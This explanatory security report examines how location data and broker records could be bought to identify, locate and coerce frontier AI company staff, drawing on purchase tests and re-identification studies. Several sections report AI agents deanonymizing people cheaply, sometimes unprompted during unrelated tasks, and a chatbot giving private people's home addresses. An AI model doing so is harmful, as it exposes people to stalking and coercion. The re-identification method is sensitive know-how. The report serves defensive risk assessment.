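# Commercial location and data broker markets as a means of coercing staff at frontier AI companies

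## What is for sale, and why AI company staff may be targets

Data brokers collect people's personal data, usually without dealing with them, and sell it. They sell records of where phones have been, lists of people grouped by presumed interests or illnesses, and files linking names to home addresses and relatives. Much of this trade developed to serve advertisers, but police forces, intelligence services and journalists have since obtained the same data. For companies that build the most capable AI models, this raises the security question of whether a stranger could buy enough information about an employee to pressure them.

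Coercion here means making someone act through threats, including blackmail and threats of violence or harm to a relative. Bribery and deception are separate methods, though the same data can help with both. As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of anyone using purchased location data to coerce an AI company employee. The concern rests on documented purchases by governments, on tests in which journalists obtained the data and identified people in it, and on inference from how spies and criminals have treated other people with valuable access. These grounds are not equally strong, so a company deciding how much to spend on the problem should weigh them separately.

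### What the staff hold

Engineers, researchers, executives and policy staff at frontier AI companies have access to different things. Some can reach the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, stresses that the thief benefits immediately, because they can run or adapt the model without doing any of the research behind it. However, the weights are stored on servers, so a coerced employee still has to get a very large file past whatever protects the servers.

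Algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge behind a model, are spread much more widely. They are valuable because they save computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Unlike a weight file, a method also carries over to the next generation of models. Insights range from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the design at the root of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An insight that short can be stolen without a download to log, so the person who knows it becomes the obvious target. The thief would still need chips, data and engineers to use it, or a customer who has them.

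Staff may also be targets because of their influence over policy and model releases, though this is purely an inference. Executives and policy staff advise governments and argue for or against particular rules, and executives decide when to release a model. Someone who wanted a regulation weakened or a release brought forward could try to coerce them without seeking model weights.

The twenty experts whom RAND consulted in 2025 rated human-intelligence threats, meaning ways of getting at secrets through people, as highly feasible for every class of attacker they considered, from amateurs to the most capable states. The rating reflects their judgment rather than a count of incidents, and the category includes careless talk as well as threats. RAND also lists coercion separately. In their summary of RAND's 2024 report on model weights for the law firm Hogan Lovells, Salminen and Bruny list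 extortion alongside bribes and insider threats. These categories overlap, because an insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it, which includes an employee who gives in to a blackmailer as well as one who sells out for money.

### From a phone to a buyer

Phones carry an advertising ID, a resettable code that lets advertisers recognise the same device across apps. Suppose an engineer at an AI company has let a free weather app see her location so that it can show her the local forecast. When she opens the app at home, a record of where she is can reach a buyer in two ways.

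The app may contain code from a company that collects location data. Developers include this code, called a software development kit (SDK), to add a feature, measure use, show advertisements or because they are paid to. The permission the engineer gave the app also covers the SDK, so the phone does not ask her about it separately. The SDK reads the phone's coordinates, attaches the advertising ID and the time, and sends them to its operator. The operator either is a broker or sells the record to one, and the broker resells it. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research unit at the University of Toronto, reports that one company whose data reached the US military claimed to collect data from 40 million phones through an SDK in 400 apps, including Muslim prayer apps and family-safety apps.

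The other way brokers get location data is through the ads shown on a device. Before an ad appears, an automatic auction called real-time bidding decides in under a second which advertiser gets the slot. To help bidders judge what the slot is worth, the auction system sends dozens or hundreds of firms data about the device, which can include its location. Firms can keep this data even if they don't win the auction, and some brokers take part in order to collect it. According to Citizen Lab, an average European's data is sent out this way a few hundred times a day. One broker that drew on the auctions claimed to hold data on more than a billion devices.

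In practice the two ways overlap, because the code that feeds the auction is often an SDK too. *Developers* (Cohen and Budington, 2026), an investigation for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, identified four Android advertising SDKs that collect and share location by default once the app containing them has permission. One of them, InMobi, claims to reach more than two billion users. EFF also monitored the network traffic of two apps, a QR-code scanner with over 50 million downloads and a speedometer with over 10 million. Both sent precise coordinates to the advertising company BidMachine without telling the user. BidMachine's documentation had stated that it did not collect precise location. The company then corrected the documentation but kept the default, and replied that app publishers are responsible for permissions and consent. The test is good evidence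 about those two apps, but it does not measure how many others behave the same way, and it covers only Android. According to Citizen Lab, Apple's rule that apps must ask before tracking has restricted the supply of location data much more than Google's changes have.

Whichever way it travels, a record typically holds:

- the advertising ID or another device identifier;
- the date and time;
- a location, from GPS, from nearby Wi-Fi or, more roughly, from the internet address;
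- the app in use at that moment;
- the phone's model, operating system and language.

Auction data can add age, gender, interests and purchases. An SDK can add whatever the app itself can read, such as the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks. Location accuracy depends on the permission the app has. According to EFF, the precise setting places a phone within about 160 feet (50 metres), and sometimes within 10 feet, while the approximate setting places it within an area of about 1.2 square miles. Precise location can therefore single out a house rather than just a neighbourhood.

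The list does not include a name. Linking a nameless record to the person it describes is called re-identification, and it often takes little more than knowing where a phone is at night and during working hours.

Much of the data is also wrong, as the industry concedes. Citizen Lab argues that a buyer looking for one person can still use a file that is 90 per cent flawed, as long as it includes that person's device. This is true, but a phone may hardly appear in the file if its owner has refused location access to most apps, and a false match could lead to a threat against the wrong household.

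### Named records and audience segments

A people-search site is a broker that sells or shows named records, such as home addresses, phone numbers and relatives. Many frontier AI staff have public names and job titles, so a buyer can start with the name and never use location data. People-search records can also help identify family members in location data. A location file may show that a phone visits a certain house on Sundays, and the named record suggests that a parent lives there.

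The two kinds of record can also be linked. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has written that advertising IDs "offer no anonymity in the marketplace" because many businesses regularly link them to names, addresses and phone numbers. Another firm may therefore have already made the link a buyer needs.

Advertisers choose whom to reach using labels called audience segments. A sample profile reproduced by Citizen Lab describes a young man in Hungary as a regular commuter who likes basketball and luxury goods, details that would be of little use to a blackmailer. Other common segments cover debt, pregnancy, illness, religion, political views and sexual orientation. The Star's *Your phone knows you’re at the doctor, and data brokers do, too* (2026) describes people's anger at finding that brokers had combined their phone locations with other data to infer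 an illness, then sold the inference to companies that push unproven treatments.

A segment is a guess about the people in it, and it only has to be right often enough to make advertising profitable. For a blackmailer, it is a hint about where to look, and a wrong guess provides no leverage. A label indicating debt suggests an opening for bribery at least as much as for threats.

### Webloc

Webloc is a finished product built on raw records, which take work to use on their own. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced it in 2020, and Penlink, an American seller of surveillance software, has sold it since the two companies merged in 2023. It is an add-on to Tangles, a tool for searching social media and the web. Customers can look up which phones were in a given area at a given time, trace where one phone has been, and get an alert when it turns up somewhere new. In one sample screen,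 the system had located a man in Abu Dhabi 81 times by GPS over five days, and another 110 times from Wi-Fi networks near his phone.

The figures for its size come from sales and contract documents of different years. A leaked proposal to the police of El Salvador, dated February 2021, puts the coverage at 500 million devices worldwide, each tracked at least once a month. A 2023 document about a contract with a US agency promises three years of history. *Another Way Police Are Locating People from Their Smartphones* (Schneier, 2026) quotes more recent Bloomberg reporting of twelve months of history and hourly updates, compared with updates every four to 24 hours in the 2021 documents. Citizen Lab could not establish how complete or accurate the data are. A year of history is still ample for learning someone's routine, and hourly updates come close to live tracking.

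Penlink's data sources are unclear. The 2021 documents show Wi-Fi network names, which auction data do not contain, so SDKs must have supplied at least some of the records at that time. The documents also show advertising segments, which often come from the auctions. Citizen Lab thinks the sources have almost certainly changed since then.

The known customers are public bodies. Hungary's domestic intelligence service has used Webloc since at least 2022, and El Salvador's national police bought it too. US customers include the Navy's intelligence office, the Texas Department of Public Safety, police in Los Angeles, Dallas and several smaller places, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, with a contract for Tangles and Webloc worth up to $2.3 million. *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System* (Mackay, 2026) adds Austria's interior ministry and reports that Bloomberg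 has identified customers in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Mexico, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel.

Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought the system for sex-trafficking investigations and then used it to investigate a series of burglaries and cigarette thefts. They searched for advertising IDs that had been near the scenes, which led them to an apartment where the phones ended up after each crime, the bar where the suspect worked, and a woman who turned out to be his former girlfriend. The police had worked out a good part of his pattern of life, the term for a person's regular places, times and companions as inferred from location records.

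Penlink disputes the report. It told Citizen Lab that the findings reflected inaccurate information or a misunderstanding of how it operates, and that they covered discontinued products and countries where it does no business, but it didn't name any. It said Webloc contains only location data tied to device identifiers, with no age, gender or interest categories. It also said its data providers obtain users' consent through SDKs and filter out sensitive locations, which it has elsewhere said include hospitals, schools and religious institutions. Citizen Lab could not verify these claims, and points to a Penlink-branded document from 2025 that advertises "demographic insights". Even if Penlink's reply is entirely accurate, filtering out hospitals removes some material for blackmail but leaves the route between an AI company employee's home and office in the data.

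### Five steps from data to access

Between a purchase and a stolen secret lie five steps, and purchased data help with some of them far more than with others.

| Step | Data that serve it | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the person | Location records near offices and homes; people-search records; segments for employment | Police and journalists have done it |
| Locate them | Location records; home addresses | Police have done it |
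| Find something to threaten them with | Visits to sensitive places; segments for health, debt or sexuality; relatives' names and addresses | Exposure of private lives has happened; use against AI staff is inference |
| Apply pressure | Phone numbers and addresses, of the employee or the family | No public case involving AI staff and purchased location data |
| Obtain access | None | No public case involving AI staff and purchased location data |

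A search can start from either places or names. The Tucson police started from places and worked towards a person, while someone with a staff list would start from names. Even an employee with nothing to hide can be threatened, because a home address and a child's school are enough to frighten most people.

What a frightened employee can deliver depends on what that person can access alone, which is determined by the employer's controls rather than by broker data. RAND grades these controls for model weights on a scale from SL1, which is enough against amateurs, to SL5, which is meant for the most capable states. Once an employee knows an insight short enough to explain in a conversation, such controls can do little to protect it.

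Different defences also apply to different steps. An exposure audit checks, with an employee's consent, what others can find or buy about them. It applies to identifying the employee, locating them and finding material for a threat. An insider-risk programme comprises an organisation's vetting, monitoring, reporting and support arrangements for preventing harm by insiders, and applies after the threat arrives. An attacker has to complete all five steps, so even one with a perfect dossier fails if the employee reports the first message.

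### Who can get the data

States are the best-documented buyers, but the documents concern policing and domestic intelligence. Uren (2026), in *It Is Time to Ban the Sale of Precise Geolocation*, argues that a foreign intelligence service can do anything with the data that American police can, but against American interests. He thinks Penlink's known foreign customers are unlikely to be doing this, but he worries that capable adversaries such as China will acquire the data and build their own systems. This is an inference, though a fairly short one, because the data are on the market and the states most interested in AI secrets have the money and the analysts. These states also have other ways of finding people, so purchased data may more often save them effort than give them something they could not get otherwise.

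It is harder to say how criminals fit into this market. A product like Webloc suits them poorly because its sellers deal mainly with governments and the price is high. Even a county sheriff's office in Arizona paid around $90,000 for Webloc and Tangles over 2022 and 2023. But people-search records cost little and may be all a criminal needs to threaten someone's family. The motive could also be indirect, since a thief can sell an algorithmic insight to someone better able to use it.

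Private individuals and companies have the widest range of motives, and many of them have no interest in model weights. A stalker, or someone with a grudge against an AI company, may only want to frighten an employee. EFF lists the outing of a gay priest and the tracking of union organisers among the past uses of location data from the advertising industry. The priest's case is closer to blackmail, because the data exposed something private about one identifiable man. Finished surveillance tools may also be spreading to businesses. *Gefährliches Überwachungs-Werkzeug breitet sich aus* (Meineck, 2026) reports that Webloc was apparently offered to the luxury-goods group LVMH, when previously only state bodies were known to use it. This does not show that LVMH bought the tool, but it suggests that buyers may not have to be governments.

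Location data can also be obtained for free. *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026), from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), describes how a reporter at the Belgian newspaper L'Echo found out where a colleague had been by using data that a US broker provided for free. The data covered only two weeks of 2025, but the reporter could still identify people in it.

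Theft can give location data to people a broker would refuse to sell to. In an attack that came to light in 2025, hackers broke into the location broker Gravy Analytics. Anyone with a copy of records stolen in this way could use them without paying a broker or having their identity checked. Stolen records soon become less useful for tracking someone's daily movements, but they stay useful longer for finding a person's home, since most people do not move every year, and for proving where someone once was.

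## How a location record without a name is linked to an employee

Location records can still identify a person, even though brokers often describe them as anonymous because they contain no names or phone numbers. Most phones keep returning to one place at night and another in working hours. Thousands of people may share a workplace and a whole family may share a home, but usually only one person has that combination of home and workplace. Anyone who can find out who lives at the night-time address can then often tell whose phone it is.

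The advertising ID links separate records from the same phone. A single record of a phone on a residential street at two in the morning could come from a resident, a guest or a passing taxi. If the same ID appears there on twenty nights, the phone almost certainly belongs to someone who lives there.

### How few people share a home and a workplace

*On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (Golle and Partridge, 2009) measured how many people share each worker's combination of home area and work area. It used US Census Bureau data on where 103 million workers in 42 states, most of the American workforce, lived and worked in 2004. The paper calls the people who share a combination an anonymity set. A set of one means that nobody else has that worker's combination.

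| Precision of both places | Median number of people who fit | Number who fit, for the most exposed 5% of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Census block (in a city, usually one city block) | 1 | 1 |
| Census tract (roughly a ZIP code) | 21 | 1 |
| County | 34,980 | 92 or fewer |

A phone's precise location setting corresponds to the top row, and the approximate setting is closer to the middle row. Choosing the approximate setting helps a good deal, but 21 people is still a short list for someone who already knows the target's employer.

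A record matches far more people when only the home area or only the work area is known than when both are. Commuters are easier to single out than people who live and work in the same area, and 94 per cent of workers across the 42 states worked in a different tract from the one they lived in. The share was highest in California, at 97 per cent, where several frontier AI companies have their headquarters.

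To protect workers' privacy, the Census Bureau had replaced their real home locations with synthetic ones that preserve the overall pattern. Golle and Partridge repeated their count on three synthetic versions of the data and got nearly identical results. A larger limitation is that they counted unique combinations, not names. They assumed, as a precaution, that someone would eventually identify any person whose combination was unique.

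Someone who knows neither a person's home nor their workplace may still know where the person was on a few occasions, such as a conference talk or a dinner that a friend posted about. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) found that four known places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of people in the phone records of 1.5 million. The records were precise only to the hour and to the spacing of the phone masts. Blurring the data further did little to prevent this, because uniqueness fell only with about the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would keep about four fifths of their uniqueness.

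Critics replied that a file of 1.5 million people is small, and that many people would look alike in a file covering a whole country. One of them, the privacy researcher Khaled El Emam, estimated that four sightings would single out as few as 1 per cent of about 20 million people. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this by drawing samples of increasing size from three months of records on a million people. Two sightings singled out 86 per cent of people in a sample of 200,000 and 69 per cent in the full million, where El Emam's method would have predicted about 30 per cent. Four sightings singled out 98 per cent of the full million.

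Estimates for larger populations are extrapolations. In a population of 60 million, the estimated share of people who could be identified is 93 per cent, and the provable minimum is 22 per cent. The true share could be well below 93 per cent, but even the minimum shows that a population's size alone does not protect the people in it.

Both phone-record studies used data from network operators, which log a phone whenever its owner uses the network. Broker files have more gaps, and a person missing from a file cannot be singled out in it. But the coordinates in broker files usually locate a phone much more precisely than a mast's coverage area does.

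### From a unique trace to a name

Early attempts to identify people from location traces mostly failed. In 2007 the computer scientist John Krumm took two weeks of GPS records from 172 drivers, estimated where each of them lived and looked up the addresses in a free online directory. He named about 5 per cent of them. The traces were distinctive enough, but the software that converted coordinates to addresses was poor and the directory had no entry for 43 per cent of the drivers' real addresses.

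Better maps and fuller public profiles have since removed much of that difficulty. *WhereUAt* (Pialat, 2023) describes how CNIL, the French data protection authority, tested a free sample from a data broker. The sample covered one week of October 2021 and held about 100 million rows with five million advertising IDs, of which only about 800,000 had enough records to be usable. To check that the location points were real, CNIL staff looked for a 20-kilometre race held in Paris that week and found phones following its route.

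They then picked 20 devices at random and compared the likely homes and workplaces with public directories and professional profiles. In about a day they named seven people whose home and workplace both matched. They could reconstruct those seven people's week hour by hour, including when the parents dropped their children at school. Twenty devices is a very small sample, so the identification rate of about a third is a rough guide at best, and CNIL does not report asking the seven whether the identifications were correct.

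AI systems can now do this work without an analyst. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) tested AI agents, which plan and carry out web searches by themselves, on the traces of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. The agents named 18 of them correctly and one wrongly. The researchers' manual check found that only 25 of the 43 could be named from public sources, so the agents identified 72 per cent of those. The agents used a commercially available model, and each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes.

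Thees and colleagues simulated the location traces by placing invented phone records around each participant's real home and, where there was one, real workplace, imitating the noise and gaps of a broker file they had examined. Real records may be messier, which would make people harder to name, but they also include real visits to clubs and restaurants, which could make it easier. Switzerland has a public register showing how many dwellings a building contains, and people listed in a public residential register were easier to name. The researchers did not time a human analyst on the same task, so the saving is plausible but unmeasured. The low price still matters for a company with thousands of employees, because a buyer no longer has to choose in advance which devices justify a day of an investigator's time.

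Other experiments have identified people from text instead of coordinates, which is relevant to AI staff who post under a pseudonym or talk anonymously about their work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues removed identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and asked an AI agent who they were. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per profile. All 338 had previously linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to identify than people who care about staying anonymous. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, and judged that it had named nine of the scientists correctly.

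*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a larger test of 822 synthetic interviews, each based on public facts about a real person. The best AI systems named 47 to 48 per cent of the people. When the stronger systems expressed high confidence, they were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time, so a user could discard most false matches without checking them. Masking names and organisations did not help much. In a sample of interviews where systems had identified the person before masking, at least one system still did so in 85 per cent of cases.

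An attacker may not need to ask for a name. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents sometimes identified people during an ordinary analysis task that did not call for it. None of these text experiments used location records, but they suggest that an AI system could identify someone by combining a vague location trace with an equally vague online profile when neither would be enough alone.

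### Following Securities and Exchange Commission staff

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities laws, rarely announces when it starts questioning a company. *Watching the Watchdogs* (Gerken, Irlbeck and colleagues, 2025) used commercial phone location data to detect such contacts. A vendor supplied records from 26 large metropolitan areas for January 2019 to February 2020, just before SEC staff began working from home.

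The researchers first had to decide which phones belonged to people who worked at the SEC. They linked a phone to an office if it met three conditions:

- it was there during at least 20 separate working hours in a month;
- it spent more time there that month than in any other building;
- the office was its most common workplace over the whole period.

They used building outlines instead of drawing a circle around an address. This excluded, for example, a phone that sometimes appeared in the SEC's Atlanta office but spent most of its working hours in a business centre across the street. They linked phones to company headquarters in the same way, then looked for SEC phones inside headquarters and company phones inside SEC offices.

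Among 2,367 companies, such visits occurred on only 0.3 per cent of trading days, and most fell outside any formal investigation. When financial companies and utilities were excluded, the share prices of visited companies did about 3.9 per cent worse than expected over the three months after a visit. The researchers could compare the records with a public document in one case, that of a home-furnishings retailer. The retailer disclosed in April 2019 that the SEC had been asking about its earnings figures, and the records showed an SEC phone at the company early that month.

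Gerken and colleagues linked phones to a workplace, for a whole institution at once, using data that businesses can buy. They never tried to identify anyone, and their rule cannot distinguish an SEC lawyer from a contractor who is there every day, or a senior official from a junior one. Sherman (2024), in *Data Brokers and Threats to Government Employees*, treats the study as a warning about staff safety, since location data can also show where employees live and where their children go to school. The study did not test that further step, but CNIL's staff had already taken it with French data.

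The study also shows that location data can expose an organisation's secrets without revealing anyone's name. By the same reasoning, someone tracking phones linked to an AI company might notice repeated visits to a chip supplier or a government department.

### The L'Echo test

The journalists at L'Echo worked with people who could confirm whether the records were correct. Nicolas Baudoux, who found out where his colleague had been, told CPJ that the free two-week sample contained about one million devices and 100 million locations. *Targeting the EU* (2025), published by L'Echo's partner, the German news site netzpolitik.org, covers two free datasets with around 278 million records and 2.6 million advertising IDs.

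The colleague's phone appeared several times. The records showed where he lived and where he had been on holiday, although he said he made efforts to avoid tracking. A digital-rights campaigner in Brussels also volunteered. She gave the reporters her advertising ID, so they didn't have to work out which device was hers, and they found one record of it in the same data. A single record shows where someone was at one moment, which is not enough to establish a routine. The two volunteers' results probably differed because of which apps they used and how often.

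The reporters also tried to identify people they didn't know. They found 264 devices in the European Commission's headquarters and 756 in the European Parliament, with an average of fewer than eight records per device inside each. From this sparse data they worked out the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. Two of the five confirmed that the records correctly showed their home, workplace and movements around Brussels. People were easiest to identify if they lived in detached houses with a name by the doorbell.

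The five cases show that a free preview can be enough to find senior officials at home. The reporters had no inside knowledge of the staff and no special equipment. They were looking for examples and did not test a random sample, so the five cases do not give a success rate.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company has 2,000 staff at one site, and a dataset covers 5 per cent of phones. About 100 of the staff's devices should then be in it, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 80 and 120. Now suppose that 1,000 other people work in the same building, for other tenants or as cleaners and guards, and that the dataset covers them equally well. They contribute about 50 devices. A device seen there regularly in working hours therefore belongs to the company's staff with this probability:

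100 ÷ (100 + 50) = 2/3

The 5 per cent coverage rate affects how many devices appear in the dataset, but it does not affect the probability as long as it is the same for both groups. If the company's staff were more careful with their phones and only 2.5 per cent of staff were covered, the dataset would hold 50 of their devices and 50 others. The probability would drop to one half, and the buyer could find only half as many employees.

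A public staff profile raises the probability that a device belongs to an employee much more. Assume that half the staff have an online profile naming their employer and, generously to the buyer, that every device's night-time address reveals who lives there. Fifty of the 150 devices then lead to the homes of their owners, who are employees with public profiles. Perhaps one of the other tenants' devices also leads to such a home, because its owner lives with one of these employees. Of the 51 matches, 50 are correct, so the probability for a matched device is 98 per cent, up from 67 per cent before matching. The buyer now also has a name and, usually, a job title.

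Of the 99 devices without a match, 50 belong to staff who have no profile and 49 to other people. An employee without a profile is therefore less certain to be identified as company staff, but their phone is still in the data.

Many addresses will not lead to a name. If CNIL's rate of about a third held here, a buyer could name around 35 of the 100 employees. At the price Thees and colleagues paid, using AI agents to try to identify the owners of all 150 devices would cost about $340, not including the price of the data.

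These numbers apply to a buyer who would accept any employee. If the buyer wants a particular engineer, there is only a 5 per cent chance that the engineer's phone is in the data. Most threats to an AI company probably fall between these extremes. The buyer may want someone from a small team, such as 20 people who can copy the model weights.

| Whom the buyer wants | Chance that the phone is in the data | Chance that the buyer can also name its owner, at one in three |
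|---|---|---|
| One chosen employee | 5% | under 2% |
| At least one of a team of 20 | 64% | 29% |
| At least one of 2,000 staff | practically certain | practically certain |

The table treats each phone's presence as independent of the others, which is not quite right because colleagues may use the same apps. Even so, a team can be much more exposed than any one of its members.

Real coverage may also be higher than 5 per cent. Gerken and colleagues report that their vendor's data captured about 10 per cent of phones on a given day and 50 per cent over a month. At the monthly rate, a given employee would have an even chance of appearing, but many phones would appear only a few times. In the French sample, only 16 per cent of the advertising IDs had enough records to use.

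### Where the inference goes wrong

Someone who allows location access may still be missing from the data if the broker doesn't buy from the companies that collect data from that person's apps. Resetting the advertising ID can split one long trace into two shorter ones. If someone works from home, the trace shows no separate workplace, so it lacks the location that would link the phone to an employer. CNIL's staff had this problem because their sample dated from the pandemic.

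The records may also be wrong or invented. According to *Targeting the EU*, brokers sometimes add fake advertising IDs to real location data to make a file look bigger. A buyer could then count more phones in an office than it actually contains. The journalist Joseph Cox, who has reported on the trade for years, told CPJ that purchased data sometimes "isn't that good" and may need cleaning first. A buyer can also match a correct coordinate to the wrong address. Gerken and colleagues found that their mapping service placed only about 80 per cent of company addresses correctly, and they fixed the rest by hand.

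Matching people to home addresses produces the most errors that could hurt someone. In the French test, an address search sometimes returned a neighbour's name, several names for a block of flats, or the name of an owner who lived elsewhere. Thees and colleagues designed their system to stop when a building held too many households, and for two people it could have named, it identified only the right household. A scientist would consider this a partial failure, but the right household may be enough for someone who wants to frighten an employee.

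Careful researchers leave out doubtful matches, but a criminal might act on one and threaten the wrong household. Such an error makes the threat less likely to expose the company's secrets, but the people in that household are still threatened.

A buyer who starts from a name instead may be able to get the address from a chatbot. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes a test in which the technology site Futurism asked the chatbot Grok for the home addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current addresses for at least ten of them, and some of those addresses apparently came from a data broker. Sherman made a more general request for someone's address to four other chatbots, and all four refused at first.

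A buyer who knows an employee's address can use location data only if the file includes a phone from that home, but the phone need not be the employee's. If the file covers 5 per cent of phones, the chance that it includes at least one of two adults' phones is almost 10 per cent. An engineer who has turned off every location permission may live with a partner who has not, and the partner's phone can still show which school the children attend.

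## What purchase tests and documented cases show

The evidence that personal data can be used against people comes in three grades: researchers and journalists have shown that the data are available, some people have used data to watch others, and in a few cases somebody used personal data to find a person and harm followed. Evidence that an engineer's home address is for sale does not prove that anyone has used it, and evidence that someone was watched does not prove that they were harmed.

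A ban on selling location records might stop someone from buying them, but it would do little against a thief or somebody with access to a phone network.

### Soldiers' records at 12 to 32 cents each

The most thorough purchase test concerned the US military. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) report that a Duke University team contacted 12 American brokers and bought data from three of them. The team first used a US web address, then bought similar data from the same three brokers using a .asia address and an internet connection that appeared to be in Singapore. The eight datasets it bought held about 50,000 records and cost a little over $10,000 in total. All of them included names, home addresses and email addresses, so a buyer would not need to re-identify anyone.

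| Buyer's address | People in the dataset | Some of the other details supplied | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 5,000 active-duty personnel | Branch or agency | $0.20 |
| US | 5,000 friends and relatives of personnel | None | $0.20 |
| US | 15,000 personnel | Fifteen health conditions | $0.22 |
| US | 5,000 active-duty personnel | Mobile number | $0.125 |
| US | 4,951 active-duty personnel around Washington | Net worth, credit rating, religion, politics | $0.21 |
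| .asia | 5,000 personnel and veterans around Washington | Mobile number | $0.32 |
| .asia | 5,000 personnel and veterans | Mobile number, marital status, interest in gambling | $0.12 |
| .asia | 5,048 personnel and veterans around Washington and certain bases | Credit rating, religion, ages and sexes of children | $0.25 |

Few of the health records would be useful for blackmail. About 86 per cent of the people in that dataset had no condition marked, and the most common condition was allergies.

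The records may also be less accurate than the sellers claimed. In the first Washington dataset, 51 per cent of the supposed active-duty personnel were women, compared with about 17 per cent of the real force, and 72 per cent were Republicans, compared with 34 per cent in surveys. Sherman and colleagues suggest that the broker had drawn on one segment of the military. Alternatively, many of the people may not have been in the military. Some records contradicted themselves, listing two children for a household in one column and three in others. The team did not contact anyone in the datasets, so it could not confirm individual records.

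Brokers' checks varied widely. Two brokers objected that the team had no website or verified company. Of the three that sold data, one wanted to confirm the team's identity by phone but dropped the check when the team agreed to pay another way. Another asked for a sample of the mail the team planned to send but sold the data without one. The third asked for little more than payment details. When the team wrote from the .asia address, one seller said it could not vet the company and withheld income and credit data, but sold the team everything else on its list. One broker had an internal ban on selling health data about the armed forces, but a competitor sold the team 15,000 such records. A broker's refusal therefore does little to protect people if another broker has the same data.

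The test imitated a hostile buyer imperfectly. The researchers had not sought Duke's approval for deception, so they gave the university's postal address for billing, sent wire transfers through it and named it on their .asia website. They had no evidence that any broker looked at the site, but one that did could reasonably have decided that the customer was harmless. The study is good evidence of weak checks, but it does not show that a foreign intelligence service has bought the same records.

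The Duke team discussed location data with two brokers but bought none. One said it did not sell records from around sensitive places, including military bases, schools and hospitals, but could not say how large the excluded areas were or whether it still collected records there. The other said it would be easy to work out where people lived, even on a base, and then stopped answering. When the team contacted it again from the .asia address, this broker offered to take a list of named people and add habits inferred from its location records. Sherman and colleagues conclude that the company can match device codes to names internally, although it described its data as anonymous. The broker would not discuss prices without a confidentiality agreement, and the team went no further.

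Fox, a researcher affiliated with the US Military Academy at West Point, builds on the Duke study but considers its coverage of brokers and audience segments limited. She argues that segments designed for other purposes can also be matched to military personnel. The same reasoning applies to AI companies. No broker in the Duke study offered a list of AI staff, but several filtered their data by occupation and place, so a buyer might not need such a list.

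### Advertising labels for sensitive jobs

Advertisers already sort people by occupation. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, examined tens of thousands of pages of real-time bidding data. Its *America's hidden security crisis* (2023) and a companion report on Europe describe audience segments aimed at people in sensitive positions. According to 9to5Mac's *Data brokers selling even more sensitive info; national security risk, says report*, these people include judges, elected officials, military personnel and "decision makers" in national security. ICCL also found labels for financial problems, mental health problems and likely survivors of sexual abuse.

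ICCL found that Google and other advertising companies send auction data about people in the United States to Russia and China, where the law gives security agencies access to it. ICCL also described Patternz, a surveillance tool that uses auction data to profile people, including the children of its targets. It put the number of people profiled at five billion. Google replied that its restrictions on data sharing are the strictest in the industry and that its policies do not allow bad actors to compromise people's privacy. But such policies are hard to enforce once the data has reached a bidder in another country.

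These findings are the lowest grade of evidence. They show that the labels exist and that the data are transferred, but a security agency's legal access to the data does not prove that it has used them. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who works on digital ethics, warned that identifying people in sensitive jobs exposes them to extortion or blackmail. Her warning is a reasonable inference, but she cited no victim.

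### Phones at military bases and European institutions

In 2024 reporters from Wired, the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and netzpolitik.org used location data to study phones around US military and intelligence sites in Germany. An American broker gave them the data as a free sample, which heise online's *Media research* puts at 3.6 billion location records. The sample covered 11 million devices, and the reporters found that 12,313 of them appeared to have spent time at or near at least 11 of the sites.

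The records were often dense enough to show a routine. At Büchel air base, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons, the reporters found 38,474 location signals from up to 189 devices, according to Lawfare, a US site on law and national security. That is about 200 signals per device, while the later Brussels investigation found fewer than eight per device in the European Commission's headquarters. According to *Anyone Can Buy Data Tracking U.S. Soldiers and Spies to Nuclear Vaults* (Cameron and Mehrotra, 2024), the reporters could follow personnel from their homes and their children's schools to hardened aircraft shelters.

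*The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how four devices were tracked from Ramstein air base to a brothel. A blackmailer would look for visits like these, but to use one, they would have to work out who owned the phone and be confident that the owner had entered the brothel and not the building next door.

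The source of these records is still unclear. The CSIS analysis states that a Lithuanian company sold them to the American broker. A follow-up article in Wired attributes this claim to the broker and reports that the Lithuanian company denies it. A company trying to get its employees' records removed could have the same trouble tracing their source, because the supplier a seller names may deny the sale.

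The Brussels investigation went beyond devices and identified people. One of the five people whose homes the reporters found was a top Commission official in a unit under its president's authority, and the data also showed where in the building this official's office was. Another was a high-ranking diplomat. The newest free sample dated from July 2025, according to heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*.

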